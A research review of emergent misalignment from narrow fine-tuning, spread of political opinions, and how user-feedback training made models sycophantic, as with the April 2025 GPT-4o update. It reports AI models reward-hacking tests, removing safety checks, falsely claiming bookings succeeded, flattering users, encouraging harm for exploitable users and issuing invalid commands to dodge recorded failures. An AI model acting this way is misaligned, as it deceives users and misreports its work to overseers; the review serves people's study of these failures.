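The answers were more odd than malicious. A model trained on ordinary Python functions advised someone with a trespassing neighbour to put up a sign and, if that failed, to urinate on the lawn every morning. Incoherence and misalignment both fell when GPT-4o made tiny edits to the human-written training answers. The researchers suspect the cause was training the model on text unlike its own, which would be a different problem from emergent misalignment.

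In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen models on human-written chemistry questions and answers from the Stack Exchange archive, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers. Both sets caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. So human data can have a broad effect, at least on these models. But the upvoted answers are presumably mostly correct, and their effect looks more like general damage from fine-tuning. The extra harm from the downvoted answers is better evidence of emergent misalignment.

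Reward hacking also failed to produce the full effect in OpenAI's experiments. A model reward-hacks when it exploits a flaw in the scoring to get a high score without doing the task. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that cheated on automated tests, and examined a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to cheat about 80 per cent of the time. Both scored zero on the 44 questions, which were the main test but didn't cover all the changes in the models' behaviour. In other tests, both became more likely to state answers confidently when they lacked the tools to find them, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal. Later work found more of the effect, and Li and colleagues include reward hacking among the causes of emergent misalignment, citing a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues.

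The form of the data matters as well as its content. Li and colleagues rewrote the same material in two formats, one in which a user asks for advice and one in which a user asks for code. A false claim about blood donation, for instance, became a function that returns the wrong eligibility. Switching from advice to code cut the misalignment rate by an average of 52.5 per cent. This may help explain why insecure code caused less misalignment than bad advice in OpenAI's experiments.

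One of the datasets in this experiment contained only harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, so a content filter would be unlikely to remove it. Anders Woodruff had reported in 2025 that such data could cause emergent misalignment.

Li and colleagues also found that the farther a prompt was from the training data, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. They measured this distance in the original model's activations, using 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. The harmful behavior therefore spreads unevenly, and a test that happens to use distant prompts will find less of it.

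### Opinions that spread from one topic to another

A model can also change its opinions without becoming malicious. Chen, He and colleagues (2024) studied this in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, using models that are now several generations old. They had GPT-4 write about 6,000 questions on six topics in US politics, with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each. GPT-4 kept explicit political labels out of the answers to make their slant less obvious. The team then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 answers that shared one topic and one leaning, after removing questions that touched on the other topics.

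GPT-4 also judged the results, labelling each answer left, neutral or right. A model's bias score S is the share of right-leaning answers minus the share of left-leaning ones, and the shift is

S(after fine-tuning) − S(before fine-tuning),

which can range from −2 to 2. After training on right-leaning answers about race, GPT-3.5 leaned strongly right on science. Some of the rightward shifts came close to 2. The models also moved in the expected directions on the Political Compass, a questionnaire with 62 human-written items.

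One hundred answers about gender were enough to shift Llama-2's stance on the economy and on race, although 100 right-leaning ones barely affected its views on immigration. A thousand slanted answers still had a substantial effect when the researchers mixed them into about 52,000 general examples, a share of roughly 2 per cent. This is far below OpenAI's 25 per cent, which suggests that a model's political leaning is easier to shift than its tendency to act maliciously, though the models and tests differ too much to be sure.

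These opinions spread only between related topics. All six were political, and people's views on them tend to go together in the text that models learn from. Zhang, Yang and Wu (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, confirmed the spread between political topics. Inhibiting a small share of the models' neurons during fine-tuning reduced it by 20 per cent on average.

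Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, found a wider spread from much milder material. They wrote right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to 200 economics questions in dry academic prose. The answers were factually defensible and passed moderation. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the right-leaning answers moved its responses rightwards on most of the other subjects tested, including criminal justice and the environment, and fine-tuning on the left-leaning answers moved them leftwards. Even responses about holidays and food shifted a little, while responses to questions chosen to be neutral, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely moved. Scores on a standard set of mathematics problems stayed within one percentage point of the original model's.

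Data that a business might use had similar effects. Sixty-two answers on topics such as pricing and revenue forecasts produced about three-quarters of the shift that the economics answers did. Fifty answers on workplace policy, written in the style of a human-resources consultant, produced about 90 per cent of the left-leaning shift. A company like the shop could therefore fine-tune a model on sound professional advice and change its politics without noticing.

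Some of the models also gave extreme answers to open questions about what they thought of various groups of people, though the questions did not hint at a desired answer. The original model never did so, but the model trained on right-leaning economics did in 28 per cent of samples. A model trained on conversations about music, in the voice of a conservative country-music fan, did in 51 per cent. Showing the original GPT-4.1 five of the economics examples in its prompt shifted its economics answers almost as much as fine-tuning did, but it affected its answers on other subjects much less, so most of the spread to those subjects came from the training.

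The effect was smaller in Gemma-3 12B, where the average shifts were 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left, compared with 0.19 and 0.17 in GPT-4.1. With an equal amount of general assistant data mixed in, the left-leaning model kept about half of its shift and still differed from the original in all ten political categories, while the right-leaning one differed in only two. Even the balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 rightwards, so data that looks neutral can still shift a model whose starting position differs from the data's.

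In another of their tests, models trained on right-leaning data became more likely to turn right at a fork in the road and to stir clockwise, while left-leaning models preferred the opposite. Political conviction can hardly explain these preferences, which suggests that word association plays some part. Word association can't explain everything, though, since an association with the word "right" wouldn't produce a coherent set of views on the environment.

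Narrow training doesn't always change a model's values in the way people expect. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name favourite teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states, using just under 100 examples for each. He expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both models' political answers changed, but in similar ways and with no clear partisan direction. For example, both occasionally rated their support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, where the original model almost always chose 9. Asked to explain such ratings, they sometimes contradicted themselves or produced nonsense. Terry suggests that the training may have taught the models to voice opinions in general, or may just have made them less coherent.

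### Changed values or bad answers?

The experiments on advice and code measure behaviour. A judge model labels harmful answers, and a high rate of such labels on questions unrelated to the training data is evidence that the model has a broad disposition to give harmful answers. It is weaker evidence that the model's values have changed, because a model could recommend a bank robbery because it has become malicious, is imitating sarcasm, or has lost some of its training in how to behave. The ideology experiments come closer to measuring values in the everyday sense, since they measure which side a model takes.

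| Experiment | What it measured | How the researchers scored it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, bad advice and code | Malicious or unethical answers | Judge model, with a sample checked by hand | Bad behaviour |
| OpenAI, reward hacking | Deception and removal of safety checks, in addition to the main test | Separate test scenarios | Bad behaviour of a narrower sort |
| Li and colleagues | Harmful, deceptive or "evil" answers | Judge model | Bad behaviour |
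| Zhang and colleagues, chemistry answers | Harmlessness and alignment with human values | Judge models | Bad behaviour, possibly mixed with incoherence |
| Chen and colleagues | Political leaning | Judge model and the Political Compass | Opinions |
| Graham and colleagues | Political leaning and everyday preferences; extreme answers | Judge model, forced choices and a public opinion survey | Opinions, and some bad behaviour |
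| Terry | Agreement with political positions | Probabilities of the model's numerical answers | Opinions, though unstable ones |

Judge models score answers imperfectly. Li and colleagues compared their judge's scores with human ratings of 200 answers and found a correlation of about 0.6, and different judge models agreed with one another about as well. That is adequate for comparing averages over hundreds of answers but poor for deciding whether a particular answer is harmful. The same team also added a few random tokens to the end of Betley's questions, and the spread in scores averaged between 52 and 74 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. Trivial differences in wording could therefore considerably change a score from a short list of questions.

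The opinion studies are partly protected from this problem. Graham and colleagues repeated their main test with multiple-choice questions that need no judge, and the pattern across topics held. On OpinionsQA, a benchmark built from opinion polls, the shifts were in the expected directions but small. The partisan score, where higher means further left, was 0.05 for the original GPT-4.1, 0.01 after right-leaning training and 0.07 after left-leaning training. Their breadth measure covers only the subjects they included, so it would miss a shift on any other.

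## Why does narrow training spread to unrelated behaviour?

After fine-tuning on wrong car advice, GPT-4o also began to recommend bank robbery, although the training only pushed it to be wrong about cars. One explanation is that training strengthens a bad character the model had already learned in pretraining. Another is that a general tendency is easier to learn than a narrow one. A third is that the spread is ordinary generalisation to prompts that resemble the training data. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) regard the question as open in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, partly because each explanation rests on a different mix of models, data and training methods, which makes them hard to test against one another.

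### The persona account

According to the persona account, a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, including doctors, swindlers and villains in novels. A character who gives bad advice makes all 6,000 bad answers more probable at once, so strengthening that character is an efficient way to reduce the loss. The same character would also give bad answers about money and power, so the model's answers on those subjects change too.

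An early control experiment fits this account. Betley's team also fine-tuned a model on nearly identical vulnerable code, but reworded the requests to ask for it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. In that context, the code was no longer evidence that its author was careless or malicious.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the OpenAI team looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations, and researchers can guess its meaning by reading the texts that activate it most. The team trained the autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data and then compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

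1. They ran both versions on the 44 test questions and calculated how much the average activation of each feature had risen.
2. They kept the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, that had risen most.
3. They added each feature's direction to the original GPT-4o's activations while it answered, and checked whether the answers became misaligned. They also subtracted the direction in the fine-tuned models to see whether their answers improved.
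4. They kept the ten features with the strongest effects and read the texts that activated them.

The strongest feature was one the researchers named "toxic persona". It responds most to quotations from morally dubious characters, and also to jailbreaks that tell a model to play a role. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature's activation had risen more in every misaligned model they examined than in any aligned one, so it may also help detect misalignment.

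Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, including one for long passages of sarcastic bad advice. Obviously wrong training answers tended to raise the sarcasm features, while subtly wrong ones raised a feature for understatement. Adding the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but did not increase factual errors, while adding one of the sarcasm features did. Fine-tuning therefore seems to draw on several characters, in proportions that depend on the training data.

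Another hint came from the reasoning models. The original o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT in its written reasoning. After training that rewarded wrong answers, it sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT" instead.

Adding and subtracting a feature gives better evidence than a correlation, because it changes the behaviour directly. But the team picked these features for their ability to change misalignment, and "persona" is their interpretation of the texts that activate them. They also knew in advance which misbehaviour they were looking for.

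### A persona subspace that exists before fine-tuning

If fine-tuning strengthens an existing character, researchers should be able to find that character in a model that has had no bad training. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model processed the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical, any difference in activations had to come from the instruction. Nadaf repeated this in four subject areas, including code, and extracted a subspace of four directions from each. On average the subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random ones would overlap by less than 0.001.

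Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice while deleting the part of its activations that lay in the shared subspace. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7 per cent of answers to zero, whereas deleting a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the persona subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time while the text stayed coherent.

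This is strong evidence that the subspace matters, but the deletion also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice. Nadaf acknowledges that the experiment can't show whether the deletion removed misalignment or the ability to portray a bad character. Deleting the subspace after fine-tuning removed only about a third of the misalignment, so the rest may depend on something else.

The extraction also used a model that had already had assistant training, so it doesn't show whether the structure came from pretraining. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) partly answer this question in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*. They found a misalignment direction in Qwen2.5-32B that was already detectable in the base model, before assistant training. A classifier based on it scored about 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Strengthening the direction in the base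 model mostly made its text incoherent, so the base model seems to represent the misaligned character but be unable to respond as an assistant with that character.

One of Nadaf's results fits the persona account poorly. In this model, the security-course version of the code caused at least as much misalignment (4.5 to 8.0 per cent of answers) as the plain insecure code (1.8 to 5.2 per cent), the reverse of Betley's finding. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the course version, but a first step on ordinary, harmless chat pushed it further still. Much of the early movement is evidently a side effect of fine-tuning on any data.

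### Why a general tendency may be easier to learn

The persona account still needs to explain why training strengthens a whole character instead of teaching one bad habit. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason. To be wrong only about cars, a model has to learn both to give bad answers and to confine them to cars. A dataset made up entirely of bad answers does not teach it to confine them.

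Soligo and colleagues showed that a model can learn the narrow behaviour without the general tendency. They added a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Such a penalty can keep a model's other answers close to the original's. Compared with the narrow solution, the general one reached a lower loss, was more robust to disturbances and had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text. On this view, the general tendency is the more stable and efficient way to fit the data, so training moves towards it unless something prevents that.

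Drake and Eberstadt's experiments suggest that how far narrow training spreads depends on the training method. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. The add-on's rank limits how many independent directions the change can take. At rank 1, 10.4 per cent of answers were misaligned, compared with 1.3 per cent at rank 64. Full fine-tuning, which can change every parameter, produced about 0.3 per cent. Their explanation is that a model with little room to change uses a character it already has as a shortcut, while one with more room builds a separate circuit for insecure code. In the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions, however, misalignment stayed low at every rank.

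Full fine-tuning offered no such protection against bad medical advice, which made about 22 per cent of answers misaligned. How explicit the harm was doesn't explain the difference either. Drake and Eberstadt had the training answers rated for explicit harm, and advice on extreme sports scored highest but caused only 6.4 per cent misalignment, compared with 21.7 per cent for medical advice.

They also tried to prevent the shift by subtracting the persona direction while they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from about 24 per cent to 50 per cent, while subtracting random directions left it at 15 to 19 per cent. They suggest that training compensated by strengthening the persona further, and that the excess appeared once the subtraction stopped. Nadaf's deletion may have worked because it left training no such direction to strengthen. Both experiments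 indicate that the persona plays a causal role, but the second shows that training can work around an intervention.

### The distance account

Li and colleagues reject the idea that fine-tuning gives a model an evil persona. They see emergent misalignment as ordinary generalisation, which would explain why it fades with distance from the training data. Let h(x) be the original model's middle-layer activations at the last token of a prompt x, and let c be the average of these vectors over the training prompts. The distance is

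d(x) = 1 − (h(x) · c) / (‖h(x)‖ ‖c‖),

which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite.

The main evidence for the account is an average rank correlation of −0.73 between this distance and harmfulness. The same calculation on the original models' answers gave only −0.07, so the pattern arises from the fine-tuning. Two choices may make the correlation look stronger. The team averaged harmfulness scores over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, which smooths out noise, and for each combination they reported the layer with the best correlation, though many other layers showed the pattern too. For the advice datasets, the nearest prompts were also the most open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. This was not the case for the insecure-code data.

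To test the persona account, Li and colleagues instructed the original models to be evil and measured how their harmfulness varied with a prompt's distance from the training data. Across four models, the average correlation was −0.08, compared with −0.75 for the same models after fine-tuning on insecure code. This counts against the idea that fine-tuning switches a model entirely to an evil character. It is weaker evidence against the OpenAI version, in which fine-tuning gradually strengthens several characters and could strengthen them most for prompts near the training data. The results also varied widely between models. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the evil instruction produced a correlation of −0.66, almost the same as fine-tuning did.

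Distance predicts where harmful answers will appear, but it doesn't explain why a model trained on insecure code becomes malicious there instead of careless. It also barely predicts how harmfulness changes when a question is only paraphrased or has random tokens added.

### Misalignment directions that don't transfer

If one general character caused every case, models fine-tuned on different bad data should change in the same direction. Researchers usually estimate this direction by subtracting a model's average activations on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Earlier work by Soligo's team found that these directions were similar across datasets, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

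Li and colleagues found that the similarity between directions depended on the format of the data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were practically unrelated, with a cosine of −0.04. In Qwen2.5-32B, the cosine between the directions from medical advice and unpopular tastes was 0.80. When the team rewrote the tastes as code, it fell to −0.12, so the directions were slightly opposed.

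An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction cut this to 1.3 per cent, but removing the direction taken from a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3 per cent. A defender who relied on a single known direction could therefore increase misalignment.

Drake and Eberstadt reached a similar conclusion after correcting for the tendency of a model's activations to point in roughly similar directions. The corrected cosine between the code and medical advice directions was 0.27, and the other five pairs of datasets fell between 0.03 and 0.12. Directions from repeated runs on the same code data had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so noise in the estimates can't account for the low figures. Domingues and colleagues found that behaviour varies too. They scored eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception,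 discrimination and sycophancy, in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could differ greatly in which kinds they showed.

Some evidence points the other way. Nadaf compared three models trained on medical, financial and sports advice and found a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes. However, Li and colleagues would expect this because all three datasets consist of advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranks attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between tokens, by their role in misalignment. Three of the top five locations recurred in every fine-tuned model, but the same heads could still carry different directions in different models.

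Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, doubt that the effect has stable internal signs at all. A few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once and protect them afterwards, but when the team corrected for answer length, the models could become misaligned again. Nadaf replies that the length mismatch was in the data Rao's team generated for realignment, so it undermines claims about lasting realignment more than it undermines the original effect.

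### A shared line between narrow and broad behaviour

Mukherjee and colleagues offer a way to predict the size of the spread without settling its cause. They fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice or to flatter, varying the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings. For each model, they measured how often the trait appeared inside the training domain (p_in) and in a different domain (p_out). The two rates fell close to a straight line after a probit transform:

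Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a rate into a number of standard deviations. A rate of 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1, and 16 per cent becomes about −1. The slope β measures how strongly behaviour outside the domain changes with behaviour inside it.

As an illustration with invented values, suppose α is −1 and β is 0.5:

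| Unsafe answers on medical questions | After the transform | Result on the line | Unsafe answers on home repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | −1 | −1.5 | 7% |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | 16% |
| 84% | 1 | −0.5 | 31% |
| 98% | 2 | 0 | 50% |

Someone who knew this line could measure a new model on medical questions alone and estimate how it would behave on home repairs. In the real data, when training updated the whole model, one line per pair of domains fitted all five models well, with an R² of at least 0.9 (1 is a perfect fit) for the 14 pairs in the main comparison. When a model was left out of the fit, predictions for it were less accurate for unsafe advice (median R² of 0.67) than for sycophancy (0.94). One exception to the shared line was OLMo-3-7B, which had a slope of 0.16 for one pair of domains, while the other models had slopes of 0.39 to 0.66.

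Models trained to flatter people about legal questions flattered them about as often on finance, security and sport. For unsafe advice, the slope depended on which layers the training changed. From medical advice to home repairs, it was 0.63 when only the first three layers changed and 0.37 when only the last three did. LoRA rank barely affected the slope. This seems to contradict Drake and Eberstadt, but their rank effect appeared only with insecure code in a larger model.

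Mukherjee and colleagues don't explain the line, but a simple version of the persona account would produce one. Suppose training strengthens a single trait, which appears in response to a prompt once it is stronger than that prompt's threshold. If the thresholds in each domain follow a normal curve, the two rates lie exactly on a probit line, and its slope depends only on how widely the thresholds spread in each domain. The choice of layers should then make no difference, which holds for sycophancy but not for unsafe advice. Sycophancy therefore looks more like a single trait, while unsafe advice probably involves more than one change.

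### Predictions about harmless-looking data

Domingues and colleagues list several kinds of individually harmless data that have caused emergent misalignment, including unpopular tastes, scatological answers and facts that hint at a particular persona. The persona account easily explains these cases, since all of them suggest an unusual speaker. It predicts that harmless data will shift a model's values when a distinctive kind of person is much more likely than a typical assistant to have written it. By this account, the shop's commission-era chats would be risky if they read like the work of a pushy salesman, and fairly safe if any polite shop assistant could have written them.

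What the data leave out matters more under the general-solution argument. If every chat favours the same supplier, nothing discourages the assistant from favouring it everywhere, or from putting sales ahead of honest advice in general. Adding a few hundred chats that recommend other brands on their merits should keep the change narrower. These chats should also help under the persona account, because they are evidence of a fair-minded speaker.

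On the distance account, the form and subject of the chats matter more than the character they imply. Favouritism learned from oven advice should spread readily to questions about fridges, less to political questions, and least to requests for code. The two accounts' predictions differ most clearly when the data keep the same content but change format. Data expressing unpopular tastes were much less harmful when rewritten as code, as the distance account predicts. A defender of the persona account could reply that a function that returns a taste in music implies little about its author's character. The probit line does not predict which data are dangerous, but once someone has fitted it for a trait and a pair of domains, they can use it to estimate how far a shift will spread.

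The opinion experiments fit none of these accounts neatly. Under the persona account, we would expect Terry's model with Southern sports teams to become more conservative, but it didn't. Graham's right-leaning models fit that account better, since their views matched across many subjects, but the account doesn't explain their preference for right turns.

Draganov's experiment with the United Kingdom is the hardest case to explain. A temperature conversion doesn't suggest a patriotic speaker or resemble a question about one's favourite thing. The wording of the training answers may carry faint traces of their source's preference, but none of the accounts would have identified those answers as dangerous.

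## Can ordinary user feedback shift a model's dispositions?

Ordinary user feedback can shift a model's dispositions, and it probably has in a product that hundreds of millions of people use. The clearest case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model sycophantic. OpenAI soon withdrew the update and named users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the likely causes. In laboratory work, researchers have shown that people who can only prompt a model and vote on its responses could plant false claims and insecure code in a small model. So far, there is no evidence that users have deliberately made a lasting change to a deployed model's values.

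### How a rating changes a model

A rating has no effect until the developer trains on it, either through a reward model or directly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes the direct route. It works on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and lowers this loss for each pair:

L = −log σ(β[r(preferred) − r(rejected)])

- r(answer) is log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer)). Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and π_ref is the probability that a frozen copy from before the training gives to it. If training has made the answer more likely, r is positive.
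- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- β is a constant that the developer chooses. A larger β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

The difference between the two r values is m. At the start, the model and the frozen copy are identical, so m is 0 for every pair. Training lowers the loss by raising m, and the strength of the push on each pair is the steepness of the loss, β · σ(−βm).

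DPO needs two answers to compare, but a thumbs-up applies to only one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) can learn from single votes. Its loss is

L = 1 − σ(fβ[r(answer) − z]),

where f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and z is the average value of r over the answers the model would give to that prompt. The push is again the slope, and the table gives its size under both methods.

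| Value inside σ | What it means | Push under DPO | Push under KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | Training has moved the model against the vote | 0.95β | 0.045β |
| 0 | The model has not moved either way | 0.50β | 0.25β |
| 3 | The model has learned the vote | 0.05β | 0.045β |

KTO therefore updates the model most strongly on examples where it has no clear preference yet. DPO's update is about ten times as strong on a pair where the model has no clear preference as on one it has learned, and stronger still if other training has moved the model toward the rejected response.

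A mild preference among users can become a strong tendency in the model. Suppose 60 per cent of users prefer a flattering answer to a frank one, and DPO trains a model on many of their votes between the two. Let m be the change in the log-odds of the flattering answer over the frank one. The loss is lowest when σ(βm) = 0.6, so m = ln(0.6/0.4)/β. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the odds rise about 58-fold. A model that chose flattery once in 21 times would then choose it about three times in four. Real training seldom goes that far, because it stops earlier and rarely includes so many votes on the same two answers. But a consistent preference for flattery across many different pairs pushes the model in the same direction.

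### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. According to the company's longer account, published a week later and quoted by Willison, the new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. These effects weren't confined to one subject, so this was a change of disposition in the sense used here.

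OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the result. The April update added a signal from users' clicks and changed the use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

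An example with invented scores shows how a change of weights can do this:

| | Main signal | User votes | Total with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Total with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The scores for each answer stay the same, but training favours the frank answer with the first set of weights and the flattering one with the second.

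OpenAI's checks before the release didn't stop the update. The standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, though some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the positive signals from users, released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

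The user trial was a weak safeguard here because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, side-by-side preferences and usage. If training has made a model better at winning approval, the model will tend to do well in such a trial, regardless of how it wins that approval.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. This is plausible, but neither account compares the update with a version that lacked the new signal. The episode is good evidence that a release can unintentionally shift a model's dispositions, but weaker evidence that user votes caused most of the shift.

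### What people reward

For *PRISM-X*, a controlled experiment, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) used ratings that 1,500 people in 75 countries had given to chatbot answers in 2023. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on everybody's ratings with DPO, and a second copy that also adapted to each individual. In 2025, 530 of the participants returned and talked with both copies, the original model, and a version that received information about them in its prompt, without knowing which was which.

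The participants preferred the models trained on ratings. On a scale from 1 to 10, a judge model scored these models 0.50 points higher than the others for sycophancy and 0.63 points higher for inclination to act as a companion. Adapting the model to each person did little to make people like it more, so most of the gain in preference came from the pooled ratings.

People then rewarded the same traits again. Each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100, after controlling for answer length, since people also liked longer answers. Training on the new ratings would presumably push the model further in that direction, though Kirk and colleagues ran only one round. The effects are modest, and not all are bad. Specific, tailored content was the best predictor of a high rating, and training on ratings increased that too.

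These results can be reconciled with *Value Drifts* because the two studies measured different things. In *Value Drifts*, preference tuning on two public datasets hardly changed a model's stances on contested subjects. Kirk's models changed in how they treated the person they were talking to, and they became slightly less willing to commit to a position. Ratings may shift a model's manner more easily than its opinions, at least when raters disagree about politics but share a liking for praise.

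Companies that train on user reactions have run into related problems. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production team that trained on the output of a model predicting thumbs-up clicks. It reports that users tended to click at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, and that this reproduced the sycophancy seen in ChatGPT. Users also often skipped the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and gave it to the final answer, so the predictor scored long answers above questions. The team stopped training directly on the predictions and kept them as an additional score for ranking candidate answers.

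A coding assistant developed the opposite habit. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor retrains its Composer model on users' reactions and can release a new version as often as every five hours. At one point, the model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward never penalised it for code it hadn't written. It also learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the system discarded those examples instead of recording a failure. Cursor says it corrected the reward in both cases.

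These habits are narrower than flattery, and they came as much from how the company turned reactions into scores as from the reactions themselves. A developer who records only some of what users think can teach a model a tendency that no user asked for. The shop would have the same problem if its customers mostly clicked thumbs-up when the assistant praised their choice of oven, because the feedback would contain nothing about whether the oven still worked a year later.

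### Training on simulated approval

Researchers can't ethically let a chatbot learn to manipulate real people, so several teams have replaced users with language models. The best-known early study is by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over repeated rounds of KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from simulated users, in four settings:

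- In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage violence, theft and drug use among users who wanted to hear that.
- In a booking service, it learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had returned an error.
- In conversations about a risky choice, such as whether to try smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with the user, even on extreme views.

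These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had safety training and rarely misbehaved. In the therapy setting, the researchers made only 2 per cent of the simulated users willing to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and gave the others appropriate advice. The result resembles a backdoor that nobody planted, triggered by a type of person.

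The usual remedies only partly worked. Adding safety examples, up to 75 per cent of the training data, did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Removing conversations that a judge model flagged as harmful helped in some settings. In the booking service, this filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking.

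Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harmful behaviour, and they call the setting with risky choices unrealistic. The study therefore shows what training can do when some users give such feedback, but not how many real users give it.

In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), two 8-billion-parameter models wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people, who were not designed to prefer harmful content, chose between two versions of each, and training reinforced the version that most of them preferred. On new products, candidates and news stories, misleading or harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

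The increases look larger in relative terms than in absolute ones. Disinformation in one model's social media posts rose by 189 per cent, from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of posts, while in the other model it fell. Real people also preferred the trained model's product descriptions to the original's in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons, so the simulated audience's preferences partly matched human ones. But El and Zou tested each model on the kind of message it had trained on, so their results show dishonesty increasing within a task and leave open whether it spreads to unrelated conversations.

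A newer experiment did find a wider change, from feedback that approved of good behaviour. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, started with 20 harmful requests that Qwen3 14B handled safely. A simulated user, told to accept refusals, praised the answers or made friendly general comments. Self-distillation then trained the model to answer without the comment the way it would have answered with it. After many rounds, its compliance with harmful requests on a separate benchmark had risen from 31 per cent to as much as 64 per cent.

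The training procedure seems to weaken the model's refusals with many kinds of harmless comment, so the praise itself probably isn't the cause. An irrelevant remark about liking owls also produced large increases in compliance, while an instruction not to help produced none. The procedure differs from preference tuning because no vote marks an answer as good or bad. The experiment is a reason for caution about learning from conversations, but it provides little evidence about the effect of users' ratings.

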